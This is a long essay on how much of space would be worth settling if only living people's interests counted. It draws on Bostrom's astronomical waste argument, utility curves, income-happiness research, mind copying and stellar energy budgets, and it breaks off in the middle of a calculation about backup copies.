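# How Far Would Humanity Settle Space If Only Living People's Interests Counted?

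## The astronomical waste argument and what remains of it when only living people count

The astronomical waste argument in moral philosophy concerns what is lost while space remains unsettled. Stars give off energy that nobody uses. A civilisation with good enough technology could use that energy to support happy lives, so each year without settlement means a year of those lives is lost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the argument and estimated the loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, cite it as a precedent for their thesis that effects on the far future are the most important feature of anything people do today.

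Almost all the value in the argument belongs to people who do not exist yet and may never exist. Without them, the smaller question is how much of space would be worth settling for the sake of the people alive now. Those people might gain resources, longer lives, safety, or an advantage over one another. Any such gain has to justify journeys that take years to the nearest stars and billions of years to most of the galaxies within reach. Advanced AI is relevant because it would do the work on their behalf.

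Bostrom uses "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delaying expansion into space. According to a reference entry also titled *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use it to mean the loss from never expanding at all, for instance because humanity has gone extinct. This second loss is vastly bigger than the loss from any delay people could realistically cause, and much of Bostrom's argument depends on that difference.

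### Counting the lost lives

Bostrom works with the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. It contains roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. He borrows an estimate that a planet-sized computer, built with very advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star, could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating enough of a person's surroundings to give them ordinary experiences adds little to that. So the supercluster could run

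10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind = 10³⁸ minds

at any one time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives. A century has some three billion seconds in it, which makes the loss roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

This calculation counts simulated people as people, which many readers will object to, so Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans only. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ of them, slightly more than the Earth's present population, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and the loss would be more than 10¹³ lives per second. He intends both figures to be conservative. An earlier estimate by Milan Cirkovic put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives per century or more, but it assumed that a civilisation could make good use of all the wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

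Later estimates differ in detail but are similarly lopsided. Greaves and MacAskill take theirs from work by Toby Newberry, who estimates how many lives several possible futures would contain. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Settling the solar system raises this to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if digital minds count. Someone who gives the biological Milky Way future only one chance in ten thousand should still expect 10³² lives from it, a billion billion times as many as the Earth-bound future holds. For anyone who adds up lives this way, space settlement dominates the sum, even if they think it very unlikely.

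### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

Lives that never come to exist count as a loss only on some views about the value of a population. The argument fits most naturally with the total view, one of five main positions surveyed in *Population Ethics*. On this view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* reports the philosopher Derek Parfit's version, that the best outcome has "the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living", other things being equal. Creating a happy person is then a gain in the same way as making an existing person happier.

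The argument needs a few more premises. The future lives have to be worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption because most people think present lives usually are. A life also must not count for less because many other happy people exist or because it comes later. He thinks the conclusion still holds if we mildly discount later goods, or if only part of what matters adds up in this way.

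Even with 10²⁹ lives at stake each second, Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should make lowering existential risk their first priority, ahead of faster progress. Faster progress brings the settled future forward by years or decades at most, while an existential risk (one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential) could prevent that future altogether. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled civilisation used them at an even rate for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would forfeit 1 per cent of the total. Raising the chance that settlement happens at all by one percentage point would gain at least as much, and if the galaxies stayed useful for longer, it would justify an even longer delay. Bostrom therefore claims that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10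 million years.

### If extinction matters only to those it happens to

The fourth part of Bostrom's paper replaces the total view with a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Nobody is worse off for never having come into existence, so on this view creating happy people is not in itself a gain. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper describes the view as being about "making lives good but not about making good lives". The 10³⁸ lives per century and the 10¹³ per second therefore no longer count.

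Bostrom's own formulation also covers people who will come to exist later, but in practice this adds hardly anyone. Any action big enough to affect the long-term future also changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and so which people are born. Two policies would lead to mostly different people being alive a century from now, and choosing one policy over the other makes neither group better or worse off. On Earth, the formulation therefore covers only people already alive and a few exceptions, such as embryos.

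What living people would lose through extinction depends on whether any of them will live to see space settled. Suppose first that none will. Bostrom roughly estimates that extinction would then cut an average of about 40 years from each life, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people alive when he wrote. This would be a terrible disaster, which he compares in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. On the total view, one second of delay in settling space loses thousands of times as many years of life, even if only biological humans are counted. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore treat extinction as one very serious problem among several, and would choose between them partly by where help does the most good. They would also have no reason to fund distant settlements, except for whatever those settlements did for people within an ordinary lifespan.

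Living people have a larger stake in space settlement if some of them might survive long enough to benefit. Bostrom suggests that a medical breakthrough that halts ageing, or a sudden acceleration of technology in general, could make this possible. He argues that forecasters' poor record makes it rash to put the chance below, say, 1 per cent, but that record doesn't help in choosing between 1 per cent and 50 per cent. He thinks even a small chance may be enough to matter, because survivors could gain billions of years of experienced life with greatly expanded mental powers. How much they would gain depends on whether more and more resources keep improving a single life, which he leaves open.

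On this second assumption, living people benefit only if humanity survives and they themselves live until the benefits arrive. The total view gives little weight to the second condition. Suppose that ten more years of precautions would raise humanity's chance of reaching the settled future from 80 to 85 per cent. Suppose also that the delay would lower an elderly person's chance of living long enough to benefit, if humanity gets there, from 90 to 80 per cent. On the total view, the precautions are well worth the delay. But the elderly person's overall chance of benefiting falls from 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9) to 68 per cent (0.85 × 0.8). A younger person whose chance of living long enough falls only from 99 to 98 per cent would gain from the same delay. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance speed against safety, and the best balance differs from person to person. Bostrom returned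 to this problem in a 2026 paper.

Bostrom's reason for hurrying is that advanced technology has to arrive soon enough to keep people alive until they can benefit from space settlement. This is a reason to speed up medicine, or whatever produces the medicine. It is also a reason to speed up spacecraft only if people would gain from launching them early.

A blog essay, *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), extends this part of Bostrom's argument. If existing people could live for enormous lengths of time, or think much faster than brains do and so fit more experience into each year, they could use a good part of the resources that the total view sets aside for new people. The essay also considers copying. Suppose a computer runs a million copies of a mind scanned from someone's brain. If every copy counts as the person who was scanned, the number of people who matter can grow without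 limit while nobody new comes into existence, and all the usual arguments for filling the universe return. If splitting a mind in this way ends the original person, as some philosophers hold, the conclusions of a person-affecting view hardly change. Physics cannot settle whether the copies count as the original person.

### Living principals

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. More generally, a principal is a person or body whose instructions and interests an AI system exists to serve. In the special case of living principals, the principals are people alive now, and nobody else's interests count for their own sake.

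This is a fairly severe simplification. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to give weight to the interests of people who are not its principals, such as third parties to a conversation. Leaving such people out shows how much expansion self-interest alone would support.

Serving living principals also differs from holding a person-affecting view. A person-affecting view is a claim about what makes one outcome better than another, and it may be false. Even then, an AI system could serve only living people because they own it and those are its instructions. The two can also differ on who counts. The 2019 essay considers possible long-lived aliens in distant galaxies, whom a signal or a ship from Earth might one day help. Many of them may not have been born yet, but they will exist whatever people on Earth choose now, because no influence from Earth can arrive in time to change who is born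 there. Their interests matter on a person-affecting view that counts everyone who will exist regardless of the choice, but they matter to an AI that serves living people only if those people stand to gain or lose by them.

The general case for caring about the far future narrows in a similar way. The Global Priorities Institute notes that this case can survive a person-affecting view, since preventing extinction is not the only way to improve the far future. Greaves and MacAskill's main example is the development of AI far more capable than humans, which might determine a civilisation's character for as long as it lasts. If only living people count, this matters only for the part of the future they expect to live through.

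People can care about more than their own interests. For example, someone may want humanity to flourish long after their own death and be willing to give something up for it.

### What there is to reach, and what living people would pay for

Bostrom chose one supercluster because it was big enough to make his point. The physical limit on settlement lies much further out. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing leaving Earth today could ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, proposes the name "affectable universe" for the region within that distance. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, at least a hundred million times as many as in Bostrom's calculation. More than 95 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe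 are already permanently out of reach.

These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown form of energy behind the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. This is the standard assumption in cosmology and measurements so far agree with it, though Ord notes that they do not yet rule out the alternatives. Under some alternatives the number of reachable galaxies would have no limit, and under others the expansion would eventually tear galaxies apart.

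The affectable universe is shrinking by about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. By Ord's calculation, a delay of 50 million years would lose 1 per cent of its volume. If lost territory were the only drawback of waiting, a percentage point of extra safety would therefore justify a delay about five times as long as the one Bostrom mentions. This supports Bostrom's advice to those who hold the total view. It also means that living people would lose little from the shrinkage, which would remove only one part in five thousand even over a million years.

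On the total view, each of those 20 billion galaxies is worth settling, provided that the people there would have good lives and getting there does not use up more than it yields. Living principals value a distant galaxy only for what it does for them, so they fund each further step of expansion only while they gain more from it than they give up.

Under this rule, the benefit is whatever reaches living people, reduced by the chance that they will die before they can enjoy it. The losses include the energy and material a project uses, which its owners could have used at home, and any new dangers it creates for them. AI may make the labour almost free, but a probe still has to carry fuel. The rule also applies to each additional settlement separately. A first settlement around another star might be valuable to people on Earth as a refuge. The thousandth would probably make them very little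 safer, so they could lose by building it even if the thousand settlements taken together seemed worthwhile.

Living people might still settle far from home. If a further step costs next to nothing, a tiny benefit is enough to justify it, and eight billion people might fund the settlement of far more space than they could ever use. Under this rule, the answer depends on how quickly the benefits of each further step fall relative to its costs.

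If only living people's interests counted, expansion could differ from what the total view recommends in speed, scale and use. Someone who holds the total view cares much more about the chance of a safe departure than about its date, and wants to settle everything worth reaching and fill it with as much well-being as it can support. Living people would have to work out how soon they would gain by setting off, how far they could go before further expansion stopped benefiting them, and what they would do with the places they reached.

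## How much of the universe one living person could use

How much space living people would want depends on how much an enormous fortune can improve one person's life. Bostrom discusses this in a single paragraph of his 2003 paper and gives reasons on both sides. Today, marginal utility (the well-being a person gains from one more unit of resources) falls quickly once their basic needs are met. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But a civilisation that could settle a supercluster would probably also have new ways of turning resources into well-being, such as longer lives and larger minds. Bostrom sees no clear reason why the value of either must fall off sharply above some level.

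### Utility curves

A utility function, u(c), gives a person's well-being u at each level of consumption c. Economists often use a family of functions in which marginal utility is proportional to 1/cᵞ, so that a single number, γ (gamma), sets how quickly it falls. If γ is 1, someone who consumes ten times as much gets a tenth as much from the next unit. If γ is 2, they get a hundredth as much. Four members of the family are useful here:

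- With γ = 0, u = c. This is a linear preference: twice the resources are always twice as good.
- With γ = ½, u is proportional to √c. It takes four times the resources to make things twice as good.
- With γ = 1, u = ln c, the natural logarithm. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, whether it is from one house to two or from one galaxy to two.
- With γ = 2, u = −1/c. Utility climbs towards zero and never gets there.

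The function −1/c is bounded above, so utility approaches a finite limit as consumption goes to infinity, as the essay *The AI Dilemma* explains. Utility is bounded in this way for every γ greater than 1, while the linear, square-root and logarithmic curves have no upper limit.

The choice of utility curve can greatly change how much extinction risk seems acceptable. In the paper this essay discusses, the economist Charles Jones asks how much of that risk people should accept for faster growth from AI. With logarithmic utility, his models suggest that the gains in consumption could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2 or more, they justify only a much smaller risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from consuming more.

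Energy use can stand in for consumption. A person today uses about 2,400 watts on average, counting industry as well as homes. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Split equally among 8.2 billion people, that is 4.7 × 10¹⁶ watts each, or about 2 × 10¹³ (20 trillion) times what they use now. Bostrom's supercluster has 10¹³ stars, so an equal split would give each person about 1,200. If every star were as bright as the Sun, each person would have 10¹³ times as much energy as from their share of the Sun alone, and 2 × 10²⁶ times as much as they use now.

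With c = 1 for today's consumption, the gains are as follows.

| Utility curve | Gain from a share of the Sun | Further gain from a share of the supercluster | Solar System's part of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, u = c | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁶ | one ten-trillionth |
| Square root, u = √c | 4.5 × 10⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹³ | about one three-millionth |
| Logarithmic, u = ln c | 30.6 | 29.9 | 51 per cent |
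| Bounded, u = −1/c | almost 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | nearly all |

Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but this hardly affects the logarithmic case. If the average star gave a third as much light as the Sun, the figure of 29.9 would fall to 28.8.

Someone with the bounded curve has no use for other stars, while someone with the linear curve would gain vastly more from them than from the Solar System. On the logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in consumption is worth the same. It takes about thirteen such increases to get from today's consumption to a share of the Sun, and another thirteen to get to a share of the supercluster, so the supercluster roughly doubles the gain. Most of that extra gain would come from giving everyone one whole star, which would take 8.2 billion stars, between 2 and 8 per cent of those in the Milky Way. That alone would secure 88 per cent of the total gain available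 from the supercluster. Going on to the whole affectable universe, with Ord's 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, would add another 18 to 23 units of utility, but would require settling billions of galaxies.

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) thinks that curves like these might explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, since there may be no incentive to colonise whole galaxies if resources bring diminishing returns. He defines diminishing returns more strictly than economists do, requiring the benefit to grow more slowly than every root of the resources (the square root, the cube root and so on). Logarithmic utility meets this definition, but square-root utility doesn't. The strictness is sensible, since the table shows that a person with square-root utility would find nearly all of their gain outside the Solar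 System even though their marginal utility is always falling. But his conclusion fits the bounded curve better than the logarithmic one, because a person with logarithmic utility would still take a galaxy if doing so took little enough effort.

### Income and happiness at the top

Surveys of income and well-being give some idea of which curve fits the range of incomes people have now. *Subjective Well‐Being and Income* (2013) compared rich countries with poor ones, and rich people with poor people in the same country. Well-being rose roughly with the logarithm of income and showed no sign of levelling off above a certain income.

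The best-known evidence for such a level came from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton. They reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. The happiness researcher Matthew Killingsworth later asked people how they felt at various moments and found no such plateau. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed his data and found the flattening only among the least happy 20 per cent. Even that conclusion may be too strong. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that they took the $100,000 threshold for this group from the earlier work rather than estimating it from the new data.

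Other researchers do find a plateau in some countries. Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, used data on more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Their algorithms estimate the relationship between income and life satisfaction from the data, whereas the usual method assumes it is logarithmic. Life satisfaction stopped rising above a household income, adjusted for household size, of about €50,000 in Germany and £40,000 in Britain. They found no plateau in the United States.

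Ordinary surveys include few very rich people, but an often-cited 1985 study covered 49 people from the Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans, each worth more than $125 million. They were somewhat happier and moderately more satisfied with their lives than average earners from the same areas, according to a paper by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues on the happiness of millionaires. Killingsworth has since compared 33,000 working Americans with two wealthy groups from earlier studies. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, people on low incomes averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, and the wealthiest groups came close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds*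 (2024) reports that both millionaires and billionaires were significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year.

None of this proves that the money caused the happiness, since satisfied people may be better at getting rich. Lotteries are a better test because they pick winners at random, but the prizes are small by these standards. Donnelly and colleagues describe a study of 137 people who won an average of about $200,000. The winners were under more mental strain in the year they won, but two years later their well-being had improved a little.

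On balance, the surveys fit something like a logarithm over the incomes people have today, with some evidence of a ceiling in Europe. They don't show what happens at much higher incomes. Someone with a billion dollars invested at 5 per cent has an income of $50 million a year, a little over 3,000 times the income of someone on $15,000. Suppose satisfaction rises from 4 to 6 over that range, in line with the logarithm of income. A further increase of a little under sixtyfold would then take the average billionaire to 7, the top of the scale. A share of the Sun is 20 trillion times what people have now. Long before anyone had that much, either their well-being would have stopped following a logarithm or the scale would have stopped measuring it, and nobody can tell which by surveying people alive now.

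### New goods and larger minds

Another reason to distrust any single curve is that the things people can buy change. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. He supposes that everyone gets more horses at once, so that no one gains the thrill of outranking others. The society's economists would find that well-being rises towards a ceiling as people get more horses, and they might conclude that their society was nearly as well off as it could be. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else.

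In his model, well-being depends on both total consumption C and the number N of really different kinds of goods. The person spreads their consumption evenly over these kinds, and the benefit from each one levels off. With γ = 2 the formula is

u = N × (1 − N/C),

provided that C is larger than N. Someone with 100 kinds of goods and 1,000 units of consumption has a well-being of 90. However much more they consume, they never get beyond 100. If the number of kinds doubles and their consumption doubles as well, their well-being also doubles, to 180.

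A person whose enjoyment of each existing good is about to level off could still use the resources of many stars if the variety of goods grew along with those resources. The new goods would have to offer something that more of the existing goods couldn't. Trammell's example of a new product that makes no difference is a loaf of bread twice the usual size, since anyone could already have bought two loaves. Owning more stars also wouldn't by itself create new kinds of goods. Someone would have to invent them, although very capable AI might do so far faster than people do.

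People also have limited time and attention. Trammell's model doesn't include this limit, but a person with trillions of new goods to try would soon reach it. Bostrom's remark about larger minds matters because enlarging a person's mind might ease the limit. By his figures, an 8.2-billionth share of the Sun would support computing equal to about 10¹⁵ human brains. A person might use it to think faster, remember more or enjoy experiences that no present brain can have. How much better off this would make them is unknown, since no one has ever enlarged a mind.

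The speed of light limits how widely a single mind can usefully spread, because its parts have to communicate. A signal at that speed can cross the Earth in about a twenty-fifth of a second, but it takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A mind distributed over 1,200 stars would take years to send a signal from one part to another. Some people might accept that delay to have a larger mind. For most purposes, however, computers around another star would work better as separate minds, and they would benefit their owner only if the owner had some stake in how those minds fared.

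### Copies of oneself

Copying people's minds could give them a stake in the far future. *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen's chapter in the Oxford anthology *Essays on Longtermism*, argues that for some people alive today, most of their expected well-being may lie in the far future. Gustafsson and Kosonen rely mainly on uploading, which means running a person's mind as a computer simulation made from a brain scan. Stopping ageing would not be enough for the strongest form of their claim, because accidents and illness would still kill most people within a few thousand years. They do not think uploading is likely to work soon, but a small chance is enough for their argument because so much well-being would follow if it did.

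Whether a simulation's happiness is good for the person who was scanned depends on what matters in survival. Many philosophers think a psychological relation is what matters, and that being literally the same person matters only because it normally brings this relation. The relation could be connectedness, which holds directly between a person at two times, for example when the later one remembers the earlier one's experiences. It could also be continuity, which holds through a chain of such connections. An old man may remember nothing of his childhood but remember being thirty, and at thirty he remembered being ten. If only connectedness matters, a very long simulation is of little use to the person scanned, because it will gradually forget them. If continuity is enough, the whole simulation can be good for them.

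It need not all count equally. Gustafsson and Kosonen find it natural to multiply the strengths of the links in the chain. Suppose each year of the simulation keeps a fraction w of the psychology of the year before. The first year then has weight w, the second w², the third w³ and so on. If every year contains the same well-being u, an endless simulation is worth

u·w + u·w² + u·w³ + … = u·w/(1 − w).

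If w = 0.99, a simulation loses 1 per cent of itself each year. Even if it runs forever, it gives the original person only 99 years' worth of good, with 63 years' worth of it arriving in the first century. The strongest form of Gustafsson and Kosonen's claim requires the time after the first hundred years to count for 10,000 times as much as the first hundred, so w must be at least 0.999999.

They doubt that anyone would choose to remember so much. Each year, a person has a reason to want next year's self to remember who they are now, but little reason to want it to remember their earlier selves too. The storage used for old memories could hold something more useful. A person who cared enough about their present self could pay for more storage, which is one way a long life might require more matter.

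Steadily better years could also make up for fading memories. If each year's weight were 1 per cent lower than the last but the year itself were a little over 1 per cent better, the sum would grow without limit. On a logarithmic curve, however, resources could not sustain this improvement for long. Moving from a share of the Sun to a share of the whole affectable universe raises the gain over today's level less than threefold, and improvement at 1 per cent a year would reach that limit in about a century.

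The much larger numbers come from running many simulations at once. Suppose someone can choose between a single copy that lives four happy years (A) and two copies that live three happy years each (B). Gustafsson and Kosonen compare two ways to value the copies from the original person's point of view. On the Prudential Total View, the person gains the well-being of every copy that bears the relation that matters to them, weighted by the strength of that relation. On the Prudential Average View, splitting in two is like entering a fair lottery between the two futures. Gustafsson and Kosonen then add a third option, A+, in which the first copy still gets four happy years and a second copy gets one.

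| Option | First copy | Second copy | Total View | Average View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | none | 4 | 4 |
| A+ | 4 years | 1 year | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 years | 3 years | 6 | 3 |

Their argument for the Total View goes from A to B by way of A+. If the first copy gives the person what matters in A, it should do so in A+ as well, since nothing has happened to it. The second copy only adds a happy year, so A+ is at least as good as A. Compared with A+, B gives the first copy one year less and the second copy two years more, so B is better than A+ and therefore better than A. The Average View rejects the first step because it ranks A+ below A. But it also has the awkward implication that a person would do better to create one unhappy copy than two mildly happy ones, since three copies with well-being of 13, 1 and 1 average 5, while two copies with 13 and −1 average 6.

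Someone who accepts the Total View has a linear preference for resources, even if each copy's enjoyment levels off. Suppose each copy's well-being is ln c, where c = 1 now stands for the consumption at which life is just worth living. A person with R units who runs n copies gives each of them R/n, so the total is n × ln(R/n). This is greatest, at about R/2.7, when each copy gets about 2.7 units. Doubling the resources therefore doubles both the number of copies and the total well-being. The total is also proportional to R if each copy's well-being is bounded. For example, if it is 1 − 1/c, the best plan gives each copy two units, for a total of R/4.

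The person would therefore own a vast estate full of copies whose lives are barely worth living. Gustafsson and Kosonen go further and accept that a large enough number of barely good copies is better for someone than any given number of excellent ones, which they think their argument for the Total View supports. Many people would surely prefer a few excellent lives if offered the choice, and an AI that served their wishes would have no reason to overrule them.

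If people did want copies, demand would grow rapidly, because each copy would also gain by making more copies of itself. Old scans would be of no use to it, since a copy made from last year's scan continues the person of last year, not the person of today. Everyone would therefore keep getting new scans. By Bostrom's figures, one person's share of the Sun could run about 10¹⁵ copies. Starting from a single simulation, 50 doublings would use up that share, and another 43 would use up a share of the supercluster.

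Gustafsson and Kosonen expect this growth in numbers to outweigh the fading of each copy's connection to the original. It easily would while the copies double every year, even with w = 0.99. But copies need room, and Vallstrom points out that nothing can keep reproducing exponentially through space. The volume that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and the weights eventually shrink faster than the volume grows. With w = 0.99, the combined weight of the copies would peak about 300 years after departure and then decline. By the time copies reached other galaxies, millions of years later, they would be worth practically nothing to the person who first set out.

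That person could avoid this by sending the scan and switching it on only at the destination. A stored mind forgets nothing on the way, so each copy would begin at nearly full weight however far it had travelled. Taken literally, the same reasoning implies that the person should also restart the original scan every so often, since the early years of each run count most. Few people are likely to want to begin the same life over and over in billions of galaxies. Either these weights do not capture what people care about in their own futures, or people care about something other than the total.

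The rapid growth in the number of copies would also make everyone compete for computing power. Gustafsson and Kosonen think people could avoid this by merging. If minds can split, perhaps they can also merge, though that may well be harder. One later mind would then remember the lives of many earlier ones, and each earlier mind would have a stake in what the merged mind does. Gustafsson and Kosonen borrow an example from Parfit, who imagined beings that merge and divide with the seasons. If people merged regularly, each person's interests would overlap with almost everyone else's.

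If eight billion people merged into the same descendants, they would have no reason to fight over computers, but they would still want more of them because everyone would gain from every additional star. Each person might even gain more than before, since they would benefit from all the descendants instead of an 8.2-billionth of them. However, a mind that remembers billions of lives has limited room for each.

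This assumes that a simulation would be conscious and would preserve what matters. Some philosophers think that what matters is an unbroken stream of consciousness. On that view, an ordinary scan and copy of a person's brain might not benefit the person at all, though Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that gradually replacing the brain with electronic parts might preserve the stream.

Gustafsson and Kosonen also mention a statistical worry, related to an older argument that humanity will probably not last very long. If someone were going to live for a billion years, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to find themselves in the first hundred. Suppose a person starts out thinking that a hundred-year life and a billion-year life are equally likely, and then treats the present as a random draw from their whole life. The chance of drawing one of the first hundred years is 1 for the short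 life and one in ten million for the long one. The long life is then only about one ten-millionth as likely as the short one. It adds about 100 years to the person's expected lifespan, no more than the short life does, so the far future would no longer dominate. This kind of reasoning is very controversial, but Gustafsson and Kosonen are not convinced that the standard replies to it work here.

Even if their argument is right, it may give people little reason to act differently now. Anyone alive today will find out within an ordinary lifetime whether uploading works, and if it does, they can start thinking about galaxies then. Living as if one had a million years ahead could waste much of the only life one gets. Waiting is a mistake only where it permanently rules out that future, as death, extinction or the loss of one's memories would. Funding research into longer lives also makes sense,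 but it would have to succeed within decades to help the people funding it, so ordinary planning already covers it. None of this reduces what people might want once the technology exists.

Copies could also serve a more familiar purpose as backups in case of accidents, which calls for far fewer of them.

### Wants that do not level off

People could have linear preferences without caring about copies. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that such self-interested preferences are coherent. Someone might think that 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, or that 2,000 blissful copies of themselves are twice as good as 1,000. Others might want galaxies for their own sake, as a collector wants coins, or more and more shrines to themselves, knowing that these benefit nobody else. Some may just want more than a rival has.

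Such a want could be too weak to notice today and still end up governing nearly everything a person owns. Suppose someone's well-being is

u = ln x + y/1,000,000,000,

where x is what they spend on ordinary comforts and y is what they spend on shrines, both in units of today's total consumption. At present another unit of comfort is worth a billion times as much to them as another unit of shrine, so they build none. As they get richer, comforts gradually lose their appeal. Once they spend a billion units on comfort, the next unit does them no more good there than it would as a shrine, and from then on every additional unit goes to shrines. With a share of the Sun, or 2 × 10¹³ units, this person would spend 0.005 per cent of it on comfort and the rest on shrines. Forethought makes the same point in general terms: the bulk of the resources will go to whichever preferences level off most slowly.

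It is much less clear how many people have wants like these. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. At a 5 per cent return, $10 million yields $500,000 a year, a few dozen times the average world income. If energy use rose in proportion to income, a share of the Sun would supply hundreds of billions of times the energy a person would use at that income.

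But the respondents were presumably thinking of an ordinary lifespan. Spread over a million years, $10 million comes to $10 a year, and someone who expected to live that long would probably name a higher figure. The survey also found a minority in every country, from 8 to 39 per cent, who wanted as much money as they could get. They tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. These people are the most likely to buy a thousandth star, though their answer does not prove that they have linear preferences, because someone with logarithmic utility would also always take more.

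Billionaires' behaviour suggests that private wants can absorb a great deal of resources. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. They can hardly be spending most of the rest on food and housing. Much of it stays invested, which gives them control over companies or a place in the wealth rankings.

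If the proportions in Bain and Bongiorno's survey held for stars, between 650 million and 3.2 billion people would still want more after receiving an equal share of the supercluster. Even one person with a linear preference would create demand for every galaxy within reach, if they had something to trade for it. They might not have to offer much, because people with bounded utility would give up their claims to distant galaxies for almost nothing.

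## What a very long life requires: energy, backups and distance from danger

Someone with no interest in copies or shrines might still want to settle space if it helped them live longer. Living for as long as physics allows requires stored energy and some protection against accidents, because any accident that remains possible will eventually happen. Protection requires surprisingly few stars, but supplying the energy could take very few or very many, depending mainly on whether people keep their biological bodies.

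### The energy budget

Suppose that the population stays at 8.2 billion and that everyone gets 10,000 watts, about four times today's average. Together they use

8.2 × 10⁹ people × 10⁴ watts = 8.2 × 10¹³ watts.

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and living people need about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of that. One year of its output would supply them for 4.6 trillion years.

They would waste less if they stored the Sun's hydrogen and burned it slowly in fusion reactors. The Sun has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, roughly 70 per cent of it hydrogen. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy, and each kilogram of mass is worth 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the store would hold

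2 × 10³⁰ × 0.7 × 0.007 × 9 × 10¹⁶ = 9 × 10⁴⁴ joules.

At 8.2 × 10¹³ joules per second, this lasts about 3 × 10²³ years, or roughly 25 trillion times the present age of the universe.

The sum assumes that the reactors fuse nearly all the hydrogen, that people recycle every other material, that the population never grows, and that someone can take the Sun apart. The figures in *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) put the energy needed for "star-lifting", the removal of gas from a star, at between 2 × 10¹¹ and 2 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram, depending on the method. A kilogram of the Sun would later yield about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules, so lifting it would use at most 5 per cent of the yield. The owners would then have to keep the gas in at least a dozen separate lumps, each too small to ignite.

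They could leave the Sun alone for a very long time, though. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, calculates that the fusion fuel in the Solar System's giant planets holds 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules. That would supply Earth's current sunlight for 9 × 10¹⁵ years. It would last 2 × 10¹⁹ years if used only to give 8.2 billion people 10,000 watts each.

People who use more energy run out of it sooner. If everyone used their full share of the Sun's present output, the Sun's hydrogen would last only about 73 billion years.

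There may also be a limit to how long people can live, however much fuel they have. Some theories predict that protons eventually decay, which would destroy all ordinary matter. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, take 10³⁴ years as the earliest this could happen. If 8.2 billion people each used 10,000 watts until then, they would need the hydrogen of about 30 billion Suns. The Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars.

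### Why a fixed number of backups eventually fails

Someone with enough energy for a very long life could still die in an accident. People who can run as simulations could store copies of themselves elsewhere and have one started if an accident destroyed the original. These backups would stay switched off until then, unlike copies that someone values as extra life.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, work out how many such copies a person needs. Let µ (mu) be the chance that any one site fails during some fixed period, such as a century. If the sites fail independently, the chance that all N of them fail in the same period is µᴺ. Provided that the survivors replace any lost site before the next period, the chance of lasting forever is

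P = (1 − µᴺ⁽¹⁾) × (1 − µᴺ⁽²⁾) × (1 − µᴺ⁽³⁾) × …,

where N(t) is the number of sites in period t.

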